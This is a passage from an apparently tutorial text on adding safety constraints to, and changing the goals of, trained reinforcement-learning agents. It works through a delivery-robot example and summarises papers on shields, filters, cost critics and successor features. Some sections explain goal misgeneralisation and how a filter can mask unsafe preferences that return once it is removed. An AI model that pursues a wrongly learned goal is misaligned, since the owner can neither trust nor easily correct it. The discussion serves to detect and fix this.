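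The owner should also check for lost skills by starting the agent in places it rarely reached during retraining, and put the old goal next to the new one to see which it chooses. The second test should include objects that have only one feature of the old goal, such as a red square sign for the delivery robot. If the robot still heads for these, the owner can add them to training without a reward and test again. If a mistake would be dangerous and the agent keeps pursuing the old goal, a new network is safer. It still needs testing, because in the simplified model above, a robot trained only on the green round sign would also value other green or round signs.

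## Adding a safety constraint to a trained agent

An owner may be satisfied with the robot's goal but want to rule out some ways of pursuing it. Suppose the floor in hall s1 is old, and the robot has a 0.1 chance of damaging it each time it enters. A delivery to depot A still earns 10, so Q(s0, left) is still 9. It would also be 9 if the robot damaged the floor on every trip, because the reward doesn't depend on the floor's condition.

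Adding a damage penalty to the reward would not have made the values much easier to interpret, because a Q-value combines all the rewards into one number. A belief map would show the robot's estimate of how often it will enter s1. It would show damage only if the designers had made a damaged floor a separate state, as Yau and colleagues did for going bust in blackjack.

Researchers usually give each step a second number, the *cost*, which the agent should keep low. Here the cost is 1 when the robot damages the floor and 0 otherwise. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formulation, in which the best policy has the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is within a limit. The robot's saved files contain nothing about this cost, so the owner needs a model of what causes damage, a simulator, or a record of trips that includes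 the damage.

### Shields

The easiest way to add a safety constraint is often to leave the agent as it is and block some of its actions. A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build one from a safety rule, written in formal logic, and a rough model of what could happen after each action. They use an algorithm to find the states from which the agent can keep obeying the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield lets an action through if it is certain to lead to one of these states, and otherwise replaces it.

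In one example, a water tank holds up to 100 litres and must not overflow. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres per second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

The delivery robot's shield also has to look ahead. The robot can only go forward in s1, so if the weak part of the floor were halfway along the hall, the shield would have no safe action to allow once the robot was inside. It would have to block the left turn at the junction, and for that it needs a model showing that a left turn leads to s1. The robot's Q-values don't contain this information. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs such a model, and argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state.

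The model can be much simpler than the environment. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield used only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board, while the agent learned from images of the screen. The agent's performance was the same with and without the shield, but with the shield it never broke the safety rules. Computing a shield took at most two seconds for each of two small grid worlds. These agents learned with the shield in place, which is easier than adding one to a finished agent.

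More recent methods reduce the work of building the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates it automatically from the code of a grid world. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns it from data and updates it as the agent collects more. Both use probabilities, so an owner can choose how much risk to accept. A shield based only on which outcomes are possible would block the left turn even if the chance of damage were one in a million.

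The owner also has to decide what the robot does when a turn is blocked. If it stops, it will stay at the junction forever, because its policy keeps choosing left. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent rank its actions, so that the shield can take the first safe one. A Q-learning agent already has such a ranking. With the left turn blocked, the robot turns right, with an expected return of 4.5.

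### Filters trained in simulation

For a robot with many joints, writing down which movements are unsafe may be impossible. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, instead trained a *safety filter*, a program that corrects unsafe actions, for a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand's policy, which they had trained with PPO, moves an object into one requested position after another. They froze this policy and trained a second network to add a small correction to each of its actions. In simulation, the second network earned a reward for every step until the hand dropped the object:

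reward = 1 ÷ (1 + w × average squared correction)

A step without any correction earns a reward of 1. If w is 0.5 and the average squared correction is 0.5, the step earns 0.8. The filter takes w as an input, so the owner can adjust w after training. A lower w allows larger corrections.

The researchers tested the real hand on 1,200 goals in each of four configurations, using four objects and six wrist orientations.

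| How the policy locates the object | Filter | Goals reached | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | No | 95.2% | 16 |
| Motion capture | Yes | 91.5% | 4 |
| Wrist camera | No | 71.8% | 88 |
| Wrist camera | Yes | 66.7% | 46 |

The filter took about 4 hours to train for each object, compared with 28 to 30 hours for most of the policies. It required a good simulator but no hand-written list of unsafe actions. The filter doesn't receive the goal as an input, which helps explain why the hand reached fewer goals.

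In tasks unlike those in training, the filter made the results worse. The hand picked up a rubber duck and set it upright in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. It screwed in a light bulb in 4 of 5 without the filter and 3 of 5 with it. The samples are small, and Chuang and colleagues say the reasons for the drop are hard to determine.

### Policies that don't expect a filter

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding a filter to policies trained without one. In their simulated game, one four-legged robot tries to reach a line and another tries to stop it. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained policies with four common safety methods, then ran them with and without a learned filter.

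| Training method | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 69.7% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 68.9% | 76.6% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Adjustable penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) | 67.6% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 46.9% | 71.4% | 22.3% | 30.6% |

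A policy that trained with the filter on was safe in 87.9% of games and won 77.5%. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots attack, adding the filter raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues explain that the older policies never learned to work with the filter. In some states, these policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions, so the filter keeps intervening and disrupts their play.

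A blocked agent may also end up in unfamiliar states. A delivery robot that has turned left for thousands of trips has little recent experience of hall s2. If it learned with PPO, which trains only on steps taken by the current policy, it may drive badly there even though it drives well in s1.

The agent's second choice may also be poor. Suppose the junction has a third exit, to a storeroom, which is worth 0. The robot has tried this exit only a few times, and its network values it at 5. This error didn't matter while left turns were allowed, because the network values the left turn at 9. Once the shield blocks the left turn, the robot compares 5 for the storeroom with 4.5 for the other exit and drives into the storeroom. Choosing the highest remaining value favours actions whose values are too high, and these errors are more likely for actions that the agent has rarely tried.

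### Cost critics

If the owner has no model of what causes damage, another option is to learn the expected cost of each action from experience. A *cost critic* estimates the total discounted cost after taking an action and then following the existing policy, π. It can learn from recorded or new trips with the Q-learning update, using the cost c in place of the reward and the policy's own next action in place of the best one:

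C(s, a) ← C(s, a) + α [ c + γ C(s′, π(s′)) − C(s, a) ]

For the robot, C(s0, left) settles around 0.1 and C(s0, right) at 0. If the owner excludes actions with an expected cost above 0.05, the robot turns right and its expected return is 4.5, as it was with the shield. The policy itself needs no further training.

The critic needs enough examples of the accident. If each left turn has a 10% chance of damaging the floor and the owner has records of only 20 left turns, there is a 12% chance that none of them caused damage (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The critic would then estimate zero damage, and the robot would keep turning left. A replay buffer from training helps only if someone can tell from the stored steps when damage occurred.

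The owner can weight the cost by a factor λ instead of setting a limit for each action. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) describes an earlier method that learns separate values for reward and cost and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. A left turn is then worth 9 − 0.1λ, and the robot turns right once λ is above 45. The owner can change λ at any time. A new kind of cost normally requires retraining the cost critic, although agents that store their expected future visits separately can avoid much of this.

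A cost critic of this kind is accurate only for an agent that keeps following its old policy. Suppose the floor on the way to depot B is also weak, and the robot damages it with probability 0.2. The old policy turns left in s2, so the cost of a right turn at the junction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Both turns now exceed the limit, so the robot has no permitted action, even though it could reach depot C without damaging anything by turning right twice.

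*FAITH* (2026) avoids this by training the critic together with a backup policy that chooses actions with low expected harm. The critic then estimates the harm of a right turn as 0, because the backup policy would continue to depot C. When the robot reaches s2, the filter blocks the turn towards B, and the robot goes to C and earns nothing. Its Q-value for the right turn is still 4.5, because that value also comes from the old policy.

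Training on a cautious policy creates a different problem. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot that handles a bag. If the critic learns only from a safety policy that never grasps the bag, it has almost no data on actions such as dragging the bag along a table. But the robot's task policy will propose these actions, and the filter must evaluate them. *FAITH* keeps a large replay buffer so that unsafe and nearly unsafe steps remain in the training data.

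Chuang and colleagues compared their filter with two that use safety critics, in simulation with the rubber duck.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction to every action | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Critic, with a search for a similar but safer action | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Critic, with a switch to a backup policy | 79.3% | 8.2% |

Objects often slipped suddenly from a grip that had looked secure. A filter that relies on a critic has to predict the danger before it intervenes, which may be why the critics did worse. The comparison covers one object, and the third row shows only one of several settings tested.

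### Retraining with a Lagrange multiplier

If blocking actions costs too much reward, the owner can train the agent again with the constraint included. A common method is to subtract λ times the cost from each reward and adjust λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − limit))

For the robot, with a limit of 0.05, turning left is best as long as λ is below 45. Turning left has a cost of 0.1, which is over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 45, turning right becomes best, the cost drops to 0 and λ falls again. Training can therefore swing back and forth between the two policies. *ShieldVLA* (2026), a paper on robot policies that follow written instructions, lists oscillation and sensitivity to settings among the known weaknesses of this method.

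The best policy under this limit is to turn left on half of all trips. Its expected cost is exactly 0.05 and its expected reward is 6.75, compared with 4.5 when the owner excludes left turns altogether. But the robot still damages the floor on about one trip in 20. That rate may be acceptable for floor damage, but not for accidents that could injure someone. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) makes this objection to expected-cost limits in general, because such limits allow rare catastrophic failures.

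Recent results with Lagrange multipliers vary a lot. *SGPC* (2026) reports results for a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit. An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier earned a reward of 966 with an average safety cost of 390, and an agent with a more elaborate rule for adjusting λ earned 824 with a cost of 58. The paper's own method, which constrains the policy differently, earned 1,046 with a cost of zero. On a four-legged robot, the first agent's average reward was 1,267 with a standard deviation of 1,233, so an owner could not count on a single run to succeed.

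Girstl and colleagues measured how often agents reached a goal without exceeding a cost limit. In a one-room grid world, the best Lagrangian methods did so in over 80% of episodes. With two or three rooms, most of the established algorithms either exceeded the limit or rarely reached the goal. However, the researchers used default settings for those algorithms but tuned their own.

### Constrained policy optimisation

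Achiam and colleagues developed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the agent close to the limit throughout training. At each update, CPO estimates how a small change to the policy would affect the reward and the cost, then picks the change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. It makes new cost estimates for each policy instead of reusing those from an earlier one. If the policy is too far over the limit, CPO first makes updates that only reduce the cost, so an owner could use it to retrain an agent that violates the constraint.

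Achiam and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far a single update can exceed the limit. The bound is proportional to γ ÷ (1 − γ)². This factor is 90 at the robot's discount factor of 0.9 and 9,900 at 0.99, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for long tasks. CPO came close to the limit in simulated tasks with a point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

They also compared CPO with fixed penalties. When the four-legged robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a suitable trade-off automatically.

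CPO did much worse in Wu and colleagues' game, where the opponent can behave in ways that never came up in training. When run on a real robot against a person, the CPO attacker broke a safety rule in all ten trials. The CPO defender broke none in its ten trials, but never stopped the person from scoring.

### Policies that take the limit as an input

Designers who expect the limit to change can train one policy for many limits and give it the current limit as an input. For the delivery robot, the best policies would be:

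| Limit on expected cost | Left turns | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | Half | 6.75 |
| 0.1 | All | 9 |

When the limit is between 0 and 0.1, the expected reward is 4.5 + 45 × limit. The slope, 45, is the value of λ at which the two turns are equally good, because λ is the reward the agent gains per unit of additional cost.

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts to new safety limits without retraining, using a planner that learns from recorded data and generates whole sequences of steps. It stayed within the limits on 36 of 38 tasks, and on 21 tasks it earned the highest reward of all the methods that met the limit. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents that also adapt to new tasks by using their recent experience as an input. They act more cautiously when the safety limit is stricter,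 and their weights don't change.

These methods let the owner change how much cost is acceptable, but usually not what counts as a cost. If the designers trained the robot with a limit on battery use, the owner cannot use that limit to protect the floor. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a filter that takes the constraint itself as an input. The filter is trained on example constraints drawn from the data used to train a model of the environment, so it depends on that data covering the kind of failure the owner later wants to prevent.

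### Filters and wrongly learned goals

None of the filters changes the agent's goal. Suppose the robot should follow the green sign but learned to go to depot A, an example of goal misgeneralisation. The sign now hangs at depot B, and a shield keeps the robot out of hall s1. If there is a back route from s2 to depot A, the robot may take it and leave the parcel at the wrong depot. The shield has worked as intended, since the floor is undamaged. Preventing the mistake would require adding a rule to the shield about where parcels go, and whoever wrote that rule would have to anticipate the problem.

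A filter can also hide unsafe preferences during further training. If the filter turns every left turn at the junction into a right turn, the robot earns the same reward whichever it chooses, so both actions get a value of 4.5. These values don't discourage left turns, so the robot may go left once someone removes the filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) points out that a critic can overvalue unsafe actions for this reason. To produce a policy that works without the filter, its method trains on the actions the robot carried out instead of those it proposed.

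Still, a shield is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's goal. A correct shield protects the floor whether the robot is following the sign or heading for depot A, and the owner can check the shield without understanding the robot's network. The owner can also log the actions the shield blocks. If the robot repeatedly tries to enter s1 after the sign has moved, that is evidence that it learned the wrong goal.

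A filter doesn't have to reduce performance either, if the agent can train with it. Oh and colleagues prove that the best policy trained with a perfect filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. A perfect filter changes only unsafe actions, so every safe policy remains available to the agent. They assume that the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe, and real filters are imperfect. In their experiments on simulated robots, agents with a filter had no violations during training and eventually performed as well as or better than agents without one. An owner who can do some retraining should therefore keep the filter on during and after it.

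## Training an agent so that its goal can be changed later

A Q-value combines where the agent will go with the reward it will get there, so the owner can't simply update it when the reward changes. Designers who expect the reward to change can train the agent to store these separately. The owner can then replace the rewards and keep what the agent has learned about where its actions lead.

### Successor features

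Dayan's successor representation, described earlier, does this by counting expected visits to every state, but large environments have too many states. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe each step with a short list of numbers called *features*. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of its features:

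r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features, and each weight w is the amount of reward that one unit of the feature brings. The *successor features* of an action, written ψ, are the expected discounted totals of the features after taking that action and then following a given policy. The same weights turn these totals into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

The delivery robot needs only three features, one for each depot. Each feature equals 1 on a step that delivers to its depot and 0 otherwise. The weights are the delivery rewards of 10, 5 and 0. The table shows the successor features for the trained policy, which turns left at the junction and would turn left again in s2.

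| Action at s0 | Deliveries to A | Deliveries to B | Deliveries to C | Q-value | Q-value if A pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

When the reward at depot A falls to 2, the owner changes one weight and the robot turns right on its next trip. The Q-learning robot had to make four trips to depot A before it turned right. If the owner doesn't know the new rewards, they can work out the weights from one delivery to each depot.

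Features can also cover things that earned no reward during training. Suppose the designers had included a fourth feature that counts entries into hall s1. If the owner later learns that the floor there is weak, they can give this feature a weight of −5. This lowers the value of a left turn from 9 to 4, and the robot turns right. This works only if the designers thought of the feature before training.

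The agent learns successor features with the usual value update, using a feature in place of the reward, so almost any model-free algorithm can be adapted to learn them.

### Generalised policy improvement

Suppose the rewards at depots A, B and C change to 6, 5 and 8. The best plan is now to deliver to C, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 at the junction. But the stored features give 5.4 for a left turn and 4.5 for a right turn, because they describe the old policy, which goes from s2 to depot B. The robot therefore turns left and misses the better delivery. An agent with one stored policy could fail the LoCA test for the same reason. If that policy leads to T1 from nearly everywhere, its features contain almost no visits to T2.

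Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store the successor features of several policies. The agent uses the new weights to calculate each action's value under each stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them.

| Stored policy | Left at s0 | Right at s0 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes from s2 to depot B | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Goes from s2 to depot C | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The robot now turns right, repeats the comparison in s2, and goes to C. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. They prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy. It can be better than all of them because the agent can follow different policies in different places. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε ÷ (1 − γ), which is 20ε for the robot.

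They also limit how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. With exact successor features, the shortfall is at most

2 ÷ (1 − γ) × (length of the longest feature vector) × (distance to the nearest stored weights)

The distance between the weights (6, 5, 8) and (10, 5, 0) is about 8.9, so if the agent has stored only the old policy, the bound on its shortfall is about 179. The actual shortfall is 7.2 − 5.4 = 1.8. The bound supports the idea that an agent will do well on tasks similar to those it has solved, but here it is too loose to guarantee anything.

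In one experiment, agents collected objects in four rooms while the rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 of these tasks, agents with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as agents that reused old policies in another way, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning agents. In a second experiment, a simulated arm was trained to reach four targets and also got better at reaching eight others that it was not trained on.

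### When the building changes

Changing the weights does not correct features that have become wrong. Suppose builders block hall s1 and open a passage from s2 to depot A. The stored features still predict a delivery to A after a left turn, so with the original weights the robot keeps turning left. An owner who knows about the blockage can set the weight for A to 0, which sends the robot to B. But no choice of weights will send it through the new passage, because none of its stored policies includes a route from s2 to A. The robot has to relearn its features by driving, just as it would have to relearn Q-values.

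In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested people for the same weakness. Participants adapted better when the rewards changed than when the transitions changed, as one would expect if people store something like a successor representation. They still adapted somewhat to changed transitions, so they probably also used a model or replayed past experience.

### Policies that take the task as an input

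Designers can train one network that receives the task as an input, instead of storing many policies. The simplest version is a *goal-conditioned value function*, Q(s, a, g), which gives the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is to reach state g. Given depot C as its goal, the robot would turn right twice. Richens and colleagues' method for extracting transition probabilities is designed for agents of this kind. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods direct, because the network outputs the value for a task without building it from parts. However, the owner can specify only a destination, and can't tell the robot that C is worth 8 and A is worth 6, or that it should avoid s1 unless the detour is long.

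The network can instead take the reward weights as input and learn the successor features of the best policy for each set of weights. Training uses many randomly chosen sets of weights, so the policy for (6, 5, 8) should already go to depot C.

This still requires good features. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, found that an agent's x and y coordinates work badly as features in a maze, although they describe its position exactly. A weighted sum of x and y rises steadily in one direction, so it can reward the agent for going to a wall or a corner, but not for stopping at a point in the middle.

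### Forward-backward representations

In 2021, Touati and Ollivier introduced a method that learns the features and the successor features together, from recorded steps without rewards. It uses two networks whose outputs are lists of numbers of the same length, typically 50 or 100. The *forward* network receives a state, an action and a *task vector*, z, which is a list of that length too. The *backward* network receives only a state. Training adjusts them so that

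forward(s, a, z) · backward(s′) × (share of s′ in the data) ≈ expected discounted visits to s′

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. The visits are those that occur when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z.

In each training update, the program draws a random task vector z and a recorded step. It adjusts both networks so that the predicted visits equal one visit to the state that came next plus γ times the visits predicted from there, as in a belief map. It also trains the policy for z to choose the action a that maximizes forward(s, a, z) · z.

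When the owner supplies a reward function, the program finds the matching task vector by averaging over sampled states:

z = average of r(s) × backward(s)

The agent then acts on the policy for that z. This works because a Q-value is the sum, over all future states, of expected visits times reward. If we replace the visits with the product above, every term contains the same forward vector. Factoring it out leaves the average of r(s) × backward(s), which is z, so the Q-value is forward(s, a, z) · z. The averaging is also equivalent to using regression to find the weighted sum of features that best fits the sampled rewards, with a rescaled backward vector as the features.

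For the delivery robot, suppose each depot makes up a fifth of the recorded states. The backward vectors could be (5, 0, 0) for depot A, (0, 5, 0) for B, (0, 0, 5) for C and (0, 0, 0) for all other states. If the rewards at A, B and C are 6, 5 and 8, the first entry of z is 0.2 × 5 × 6 = 6, and z is (6, 5, 8). The policy for this z delivers to C, so the forward vector for a right turn is (0, 0, 0.9), which gives the turn a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The forward vector for a left turn is (0.9, 0, 0), which gives a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The robot therefore turns right and goes to C, without a stored library of policies.

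If the products match the true visits exactly, the agent has an optimal policy for every possible reward function. With vectors of limited length, an exact match is usually impossible, and the guarantee holds only for rewards that are weighted sums of the backward vector's entries. In this example, the vectors contain nothing about the halls, so they can't represent a penalty for entering s1.

A learned vector can be much shorter than a list with one number per place. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of n positions on which an agent can step either way. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle, are enough to give the best policy for reaching any position, however large n is.

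*Zero-shot reinforcement learning* means producing a good policy for a new reward without further training or planning. Researchers call agents that can do this *behavioural foundation models*, by analogy with language models that people can prompt to do many tasks.

### Results on benchmarks and humanoid robots

Touati and colleagues tested forward-backward representations and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. For most tasks, the agent learned the goal from 10,000 states labelled with rewards. The researchers compared the results with those of TD3, a model-free actor-critic algorithm that they trained separately for each task on the same data. The forward-backward agent reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on the best of three datasets. The best successor features reached 74%, and most of the others were inconsistent. All the environments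 were deterministic and fairly small.

A humanoid is harder to train because random exploration mostly produces falls. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) therefore added a second training signal that favours movements like those in 29 hours of recorded human motion. The table compares their simulated humanoid, Meta Motivo, with the best algorithm trained for each task.

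| Test | Model with 25 million parameters | Model with 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned on 45 reward functions | 61% | 72% |
| Success at reaching 50 poses | 48% | 67% |
| Success at copying unseen motions | 88% | 89% |

The smaller model took about 12 seconds to interpret a new reward and act for 300 steps. A planner with access to the exact simulator earned about 18% more reward but needed at least 30 minutes. The lower reward didn't always mean visibly worse behaviour. Fifty people who watched clips judged that the model and TD3 solved the reward tasks about equally often, and found the model's movements more human-like in 83% of cases. But the model did badly on movements unlike the recordings, such as those on the ground. It also couldn't navigate or handle objects, because it received information only about its own body.

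In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. They trained the policy in simulation with randomly varied friction, masses and sensor noise, and gave it only a history of what the real robot can measure. The same network could then copy motions, reach poses and follow reward functions on the real robot without retraining.

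These adjustments may reduce performance. In simulation, an idealised version with full information and fixed physics averaged 299 on the reward tasks, compared with 222 for the deployable version under varied physics. For poses the model couldn't reach well at first, Li and colleagues searched for a better task vector by running trials in the simulator, without changing the networks.

### Choosing a better task vector

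Regression can select the wrong policy even when good ones are available, because it minimises the average error over all sampled states, and the states that matter most may be rare.

Suppose a model has a single feature, which is 1 at the depot and −1 in the halls. The owner wants the reward to be 10 for a delivery and 0.2 for each step of driving, and labels one depot state and 99 hall states with these values. The regression weight is (10 − 99 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = −0.098. The reconstructed reward is −0.098 at the depot and 0.098 in the halls, so the agent will drive around and avoid delivering.

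In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) start from the regression's answer and adjust the task vector. Their method, BLS, increases the gap between the reconstructed rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving too far from the original reconstruction. In the example, emphasizing the gap enough would make the feature's weight positive and send the robot to the depot. The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the networks unchanged.

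They tested it on nine navigation and manipulation tasks with rare rewards, using five ways of learning features.

| Method | Average success rate | Extra trials for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 28.7% | None |
| BLS | 35.1% | None |
| ReLA, which trains an extra critic | 20.8% | 20 episodes |
| LoLA, which searches over task vectors | 27.7% | 20 episodes |

ReLA and LoLA may have scored low partly because the benchmark's 20 episodes might contain few rewards. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* that earlier work that introduced this kind of adaptation improved on zero-shot performance by 10–40%.

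BLS also helped on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with more frequent rewards. With one type of features, its success rate on the nine tasks was 39.1%, about the same as a goal-conditioned agent's 37.7%. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they would like to optimise how closely the agent's visits match those of the best policy, and that increasing the gap is a practical substitute. Success was still rare on some tasks, such as those with two cubes to move, where the average was 7.3%.

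### Learning a reward by trial and error

These methods require the owner to label a set of states with rewards. That may be impossible if the reward is a customer's reaction or the price of electricity. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) lets the agent find the task vector by acting. At each step, it chooses a vector with a high estimated return plus a bonus for visiting features it is uncertain about.

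If each feature marks one region, the uncertainty about a region depends on how often the agent has visited it. With the method's smoothing constant at 1, a delivery robot that had made nine deliveries to A and none to C would give C a bonus about three times as large as A's. The robot already has policies for reaching both depots, so it can test C directly instead of waiting for random turns to take it there. Bagot and colleagues have shown this working only in a proof of concept on a 9-by-9 grid.

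Rupf and colleagues developed a similar method, OpTI-BFM. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that agents using it matched the usual regression in another grid world, although their performance was only just levelling off after six episodes. With either method, an owner can avoid labelling thousands of states, but the agent will make some bad choices while it learns what the owner wants.

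### What the data and features must cover

A reward-free agent can learn only from the steps in its data. If no recorded trip went to depot C, the robot won't learn to get there, even if C is given a high weight. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier zero-shot methods do worse on small datasets with little variety, and that a more cautious version of forward-backward training addresses this.

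Features of different states can also become increasingly similar during training, which reduces the range of rewards they can express. Jajoo and colleagues found that this happens when an agent learns features by predicting the next state's features from the current state's. Adding a penalty for similarity kept the features distinct, and the resulting agents did well even on narrow datasets where other methods failed.

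Using more features doesn't necessarily help. In one of Tu and colleagues' mazes, ordinary regression had a success rate of 74.3% with 50 features but 9.2% with 500. BLS reached 79.6% with 500, so the larger model had learned useful policies that regression didn't select.

Extra features can also weaken training. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) point out that most random task vectors reward combinations of features that the agent can hardly influence. They prove that, for a random task, the average variance in return between policies is the total variance in the policies' expected features divided by the number of features. If 50 features have only the same total variance as five would, the variance in return is a tenth as large, which makes good policies hard to distinguish from bad ones during training. Drawing the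 task vectors from recorded behaviour instead improved zero-shot performance by an average of 20%.

### Changes in dynamics

A task vector describes a reward, so the agent cannot tell from it that the floor has become slippery. Grigsby and colleagues trained behavioural foundation models in several grid worlds with different layouts and found that the models failed to adapt, although they had handled new rewards in a single layout. Without information about the current layout, a policy learns a compromise between the layouts.

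The researchers partly remedy this with a network that infers the current dynamics from recent steps and gives the agent this estimate. They tested it on a simulated G1 humanoid copying recorded motions in wind and altered gravity. The table shows the average error in joint position.

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unseen wind and gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions only | 117.2 | 194.7 |
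| Varied conditions | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied conditions, with inferred dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Training on varied conditions made the humanoid more robust but less accurate in familiar ones. Inferring the dynamics recovered most of the lost accuracy and helped a little in unseen conditions. For the delivery robot, this suggests training in many buildings and letting the agent work out which kind it is in from its first few moves. It would still have trouble with a change unlike anything in those buildings.

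### Whether these agents are easier to inspect

The delivery robot's table of successor features is easy to read because its designers chose features with plain meanings. It shows that a left turn leads to A and a right turn to B, which the Q-values of 9 and 4.5 don't show. Bagot and colleagues' experiments used one set of features that marked separate regions of the grid and another, harder to interpret, that consisted of smooth patterns spread across the whole grid.

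Averaging the sine and cosine features for a ring can make different behaviors look the same. Ignoring discounting, a robot that divides its time equally between two opposite positions averages zero on both features, and so does a robot that spends equal time at every position. Li and colleagues describe their humanoid's task space as explainable. A user can find the point in it that matches a pose or a motion, but this doesn't give each number in the vector a meaning of its own.

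A common training shortcut makes the individual numbers even less trustworthy. Touati and colleagues got better performance from successor features by training only the features' weighted total, which is all the policy uses. With weights of 10, 5 and 0, a network could then output 0.5 deliveries to A, 0.8 to B and 0.3 to C for a left turn. The total, 5 + 4 + 0 = 9, is correct, but the individual numbers are wrong because the robot always goes to A.

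Forward-backward training, by contrast, also fits the predicted visits to individual states. The holder can therefore estimate visits to a particular place without interpreting the numbers in the vectors. For depot A, they would compute the backward vector, (5, 0, 0), and take its dot product with the forward vector for a left turn, (0.9, 0, 0). Multiplying the result by A's share of the data gives 0.9 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.9 expected visits. Vectors with few entries make these estimates less precise, so the holder should compare some of them with real or simulated trips before relying on the rest.

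The owner supplies the goal, so it is easier to examine than in an ordinary model-free agent. The owner can calculate the reconstructed reward for any state and look for surprises before the agent moves. In the example with one feature, this check would have shown that the halls scored higher than the depot.

It can also expose the ambiguity that leads to goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the features include "at the green sign" and "at depot A", and the sign hung at A in every labelled state. The smallest weights that fit the rewards perfectly are 5 for each feature. If the sign moves to B, both depots are worth 5, so the robot has no reason to prefer the right one. An owner who notices this can set the weights by hand to 10 for the sign and 0 for depot A.

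That corrects the goal the robot receives, but the policy must also have learned to act on it. If the sign never moved in the recorded trips either, the network had no chance to learn that the two features can occur separately, and the robot may still drive to depot A. The owner should move the sign and test the robot, as with any other agent.

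## Inspecting and redirecting language-model agents

The agents in the previous section take a new goal as a list of numbers. A language model takes one as a sentence and can also answer questions, but this does not remove all the difficulties described so far. Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot. At the junction, it reads a description of the situation, writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with "left" or "right". The owner could ask it where a left turn leads, or tell it that depot A has closed. Both can work, but the answer may not describe what causes the turn, and the instruction does not undo the effects of earlier training.

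### What pretraining adds to a model-free policy

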